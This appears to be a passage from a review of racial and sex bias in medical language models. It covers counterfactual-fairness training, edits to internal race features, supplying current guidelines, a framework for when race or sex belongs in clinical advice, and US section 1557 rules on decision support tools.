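Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, changed the model itself through training. A stronger "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answered about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA with no mention of the patient's race or gender. The researchers then added a randomly chosen identity to each question and had the model in training answer it twice. They labeled the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as preferred and the other as rejected.

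Training then made the winning answer more likely than the losing one. For each pair, it reduced this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the winner − average log-probability of the loser) − γ)

The averages are per token, so a long answer has no built-in advantage. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers choose β and γ. The loss is small once the winning answer's average is far enough above the losing answer's, and γ sets how far.

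Researchers trained four small open models and tested them on pain treatment, referrals and judgements about patients in triage. Before training, one medical model, Llama 3-OpenBioLLM, gave some groups of patients a much higher chance of advanced imaging than others with the same case. The gap between groups exceeded 15 percentage points on six of ten questions and reached 35 on one. Training reduced the differences in every model, by varying amounts. Accuracy on 500 questions about medical research didn't fall much. Training worked almost as well when each model was its own teacher, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from practice in being consistent.

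The method has the same weakness as deletion. The teacher model isn't given the patient's demographic details, so the trained model learns to answer as if they were missing. That is appropriate for a broken leg but not for fibroids, where race and sex are medically relevant. Poulain and colleagues recognise that the training questions must exclude cases with a justified difference between groups, but they didn't test whether the trained models still mention such differences when they should. A model could therefore pass all their tests and still make more equity omissions than before. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes are out of date.

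### Editing the model's internal signals for race

Researchers have also tried to switch off a model's internal signal for race. When Gemma-2 invented patients with fibroids, this reduced the skew more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did. Black patients made up 73 percent of the cases with the signal switched off and 84 percent with the instruction. On real notes, the instruction worked better. It usually helped, whereas switching off several race-related features had no effect in three of the five tests and hardly any in the other two. Information about race seems to mix with medical information in a long note, so it is difficult to remove one without damaging the other.

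Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, edited individual units inside three small open models. They gave the models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's background through language or country, and asked for the patient's race. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. The researchers then found the units most associated with each model's most common wrong label, reversed their effect and amplified it fivefold. This corrected all of those errors in Qwen2.5 7B, about 80 percent in Llama and 75 percent in Mistral 7B. When they amplified the reversed effect twentyfold, Qwen became unstable and answered "unknown" 63 percent of the time.

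Those figures cover only sentences that the models had got wrong. Suppressing the label "Asian" will correct cases where a model has called a white patient Asian, but it could also make the model mislabel patients who are Asian. Hu and colleagues also didn't test diagnosis or treatment, so their results show that these units influence a guess about race, but not that suppressing them would make care fairer.

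### Supplying current guidelines

The obvious way to stop a model from using an outdated formula is to give it the current one, which products that search the medical literature are already designed to do. It is unclear whether this removes race correction. None of the experiments described here put the 2021 kidney formula in the prompt and checked whether the race multiplier disappeared.

A simple test would run Han and colleagues' 20,000 imaginary patients through the models again, once with the formula and once without. If the remedy works, GPT-4's factor of 1.153 for Black patients should fall to 1.00. A second version should let the model search for the guideline itself, because a search may return one of the many older papers that use the multiplier.

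For calculations, a more reliable design would have the model send the patient's creatinine, age and sex to a calculator that has no field for race. The calculator couldn't apply the race multiplier, but the model could still adjust the result when explaining it.

### Three questions for each use of race or sex

Neither always ignoring race nor always considering it gives good answers, so each use of race or sex needs its own check of whether it changes the advice, whether good evidence supports it, and whether the factor it stands in for can be measured more directly.

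| Use | Changes the advice? | Good evidence? | More direct measure? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in a kidney estimate | Yes, near a treatment threshold | No | Measured kidney filtration | Leave it out |
| Sex in a kidney estimate | Yes | Yes, through average muscle mass | Measured kidney filtration, but it is laborious | Use it until someone measures |
| Race in judging the risk of fibroids | Yes, it strengthens the case for an early scan | Yes, from scans of women not seeking treatment | Ultrasound | Use it to decide on the scan, then go by the scan |
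| Race as a reason to doubt endometriosis | Yes, it can delay the diagnosis | No, because doctors may miss more cases in Black women | Symptoms, examination and ultrasound | Leave it out |
| Race as a warning of a slow endometriosis diagnosis | Yes, it is a reason to follow up sooner | Some, from one large US comparison | The patient's own history of appointments | Ask about her history and mention the disparity |

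Endometriosis appears twice because a model can use a patient's race in harmful or helpful ways. It shouldn't tell a Black woman that her race makes her unlikely to have the disease. It can tell her that Black women have waited longer for a diagnosis, ask how long she has had pain and what doctors have said, and advise her to go back if treatment fails. A model that ignores her race avoids the mistake but can't warn her about delayed diagnosis.

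Race or sex can still be relevant until the result of a more direct measure is available. An ultrasound shows fibroids far better than race predicts them, but a woman has to get the ultrasound first. Once she has the result, her race adds little information about whether she has fibroids.

The evidence is often harder to judge than in these examples. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from the kidney and lung formulas and from calculators for heart disease risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that adding race to a calculator can sometimes reduce a disparity and removing it can sometimes increase one, so the second question needs a separate answer for each calculator.

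Clinicians and developers can use the three questions to judge answers, but the questions may not work as instructions to a model. Given Mardian and Liu's results, a developer who wants to put the questions in a prompt should first check that the prompt doesn't make the model assign a race to patients who never stated one.

### Legal duties in the United States

A US civil rights rule, 45 CFR 92.210, implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, sex or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives May 1, 2025 as the compliance date.

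The federal code still contained the rule on July 16, 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). This is good evidence that the rule was in force then, but it may have changed since, so a hospital relying on it in late 2026 should check the current text.

The rule mostly doesn't apply to consumer chatbots. It defines a decision support tool as one that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions in its own health programmes. Covered entities are the US Department of Health and Human Services, organisations that receive its financial assistance, and the insurance exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act. A hospital that takes Medicare or Medicaid money and uses a language model for triage has duties under the rule. A company whose chatbot answers a patient at home generally doesn't, unless it receives financial assistance from the department.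 Selling services to the department under an ordinary procurement contract doesn't count as assistance.

Even for hospitals, it is unclear how the duty to identify risky tools applies to a language model. The old kidney formula plainly used race as an input, because it had a term for race. A general chatbot has no such term, but it may read "34-year-old Black woman" in the first line of a note. If the hospital deletes that line, it could argue that the tool no longer measures race, even though the rest of the note may reveal it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.
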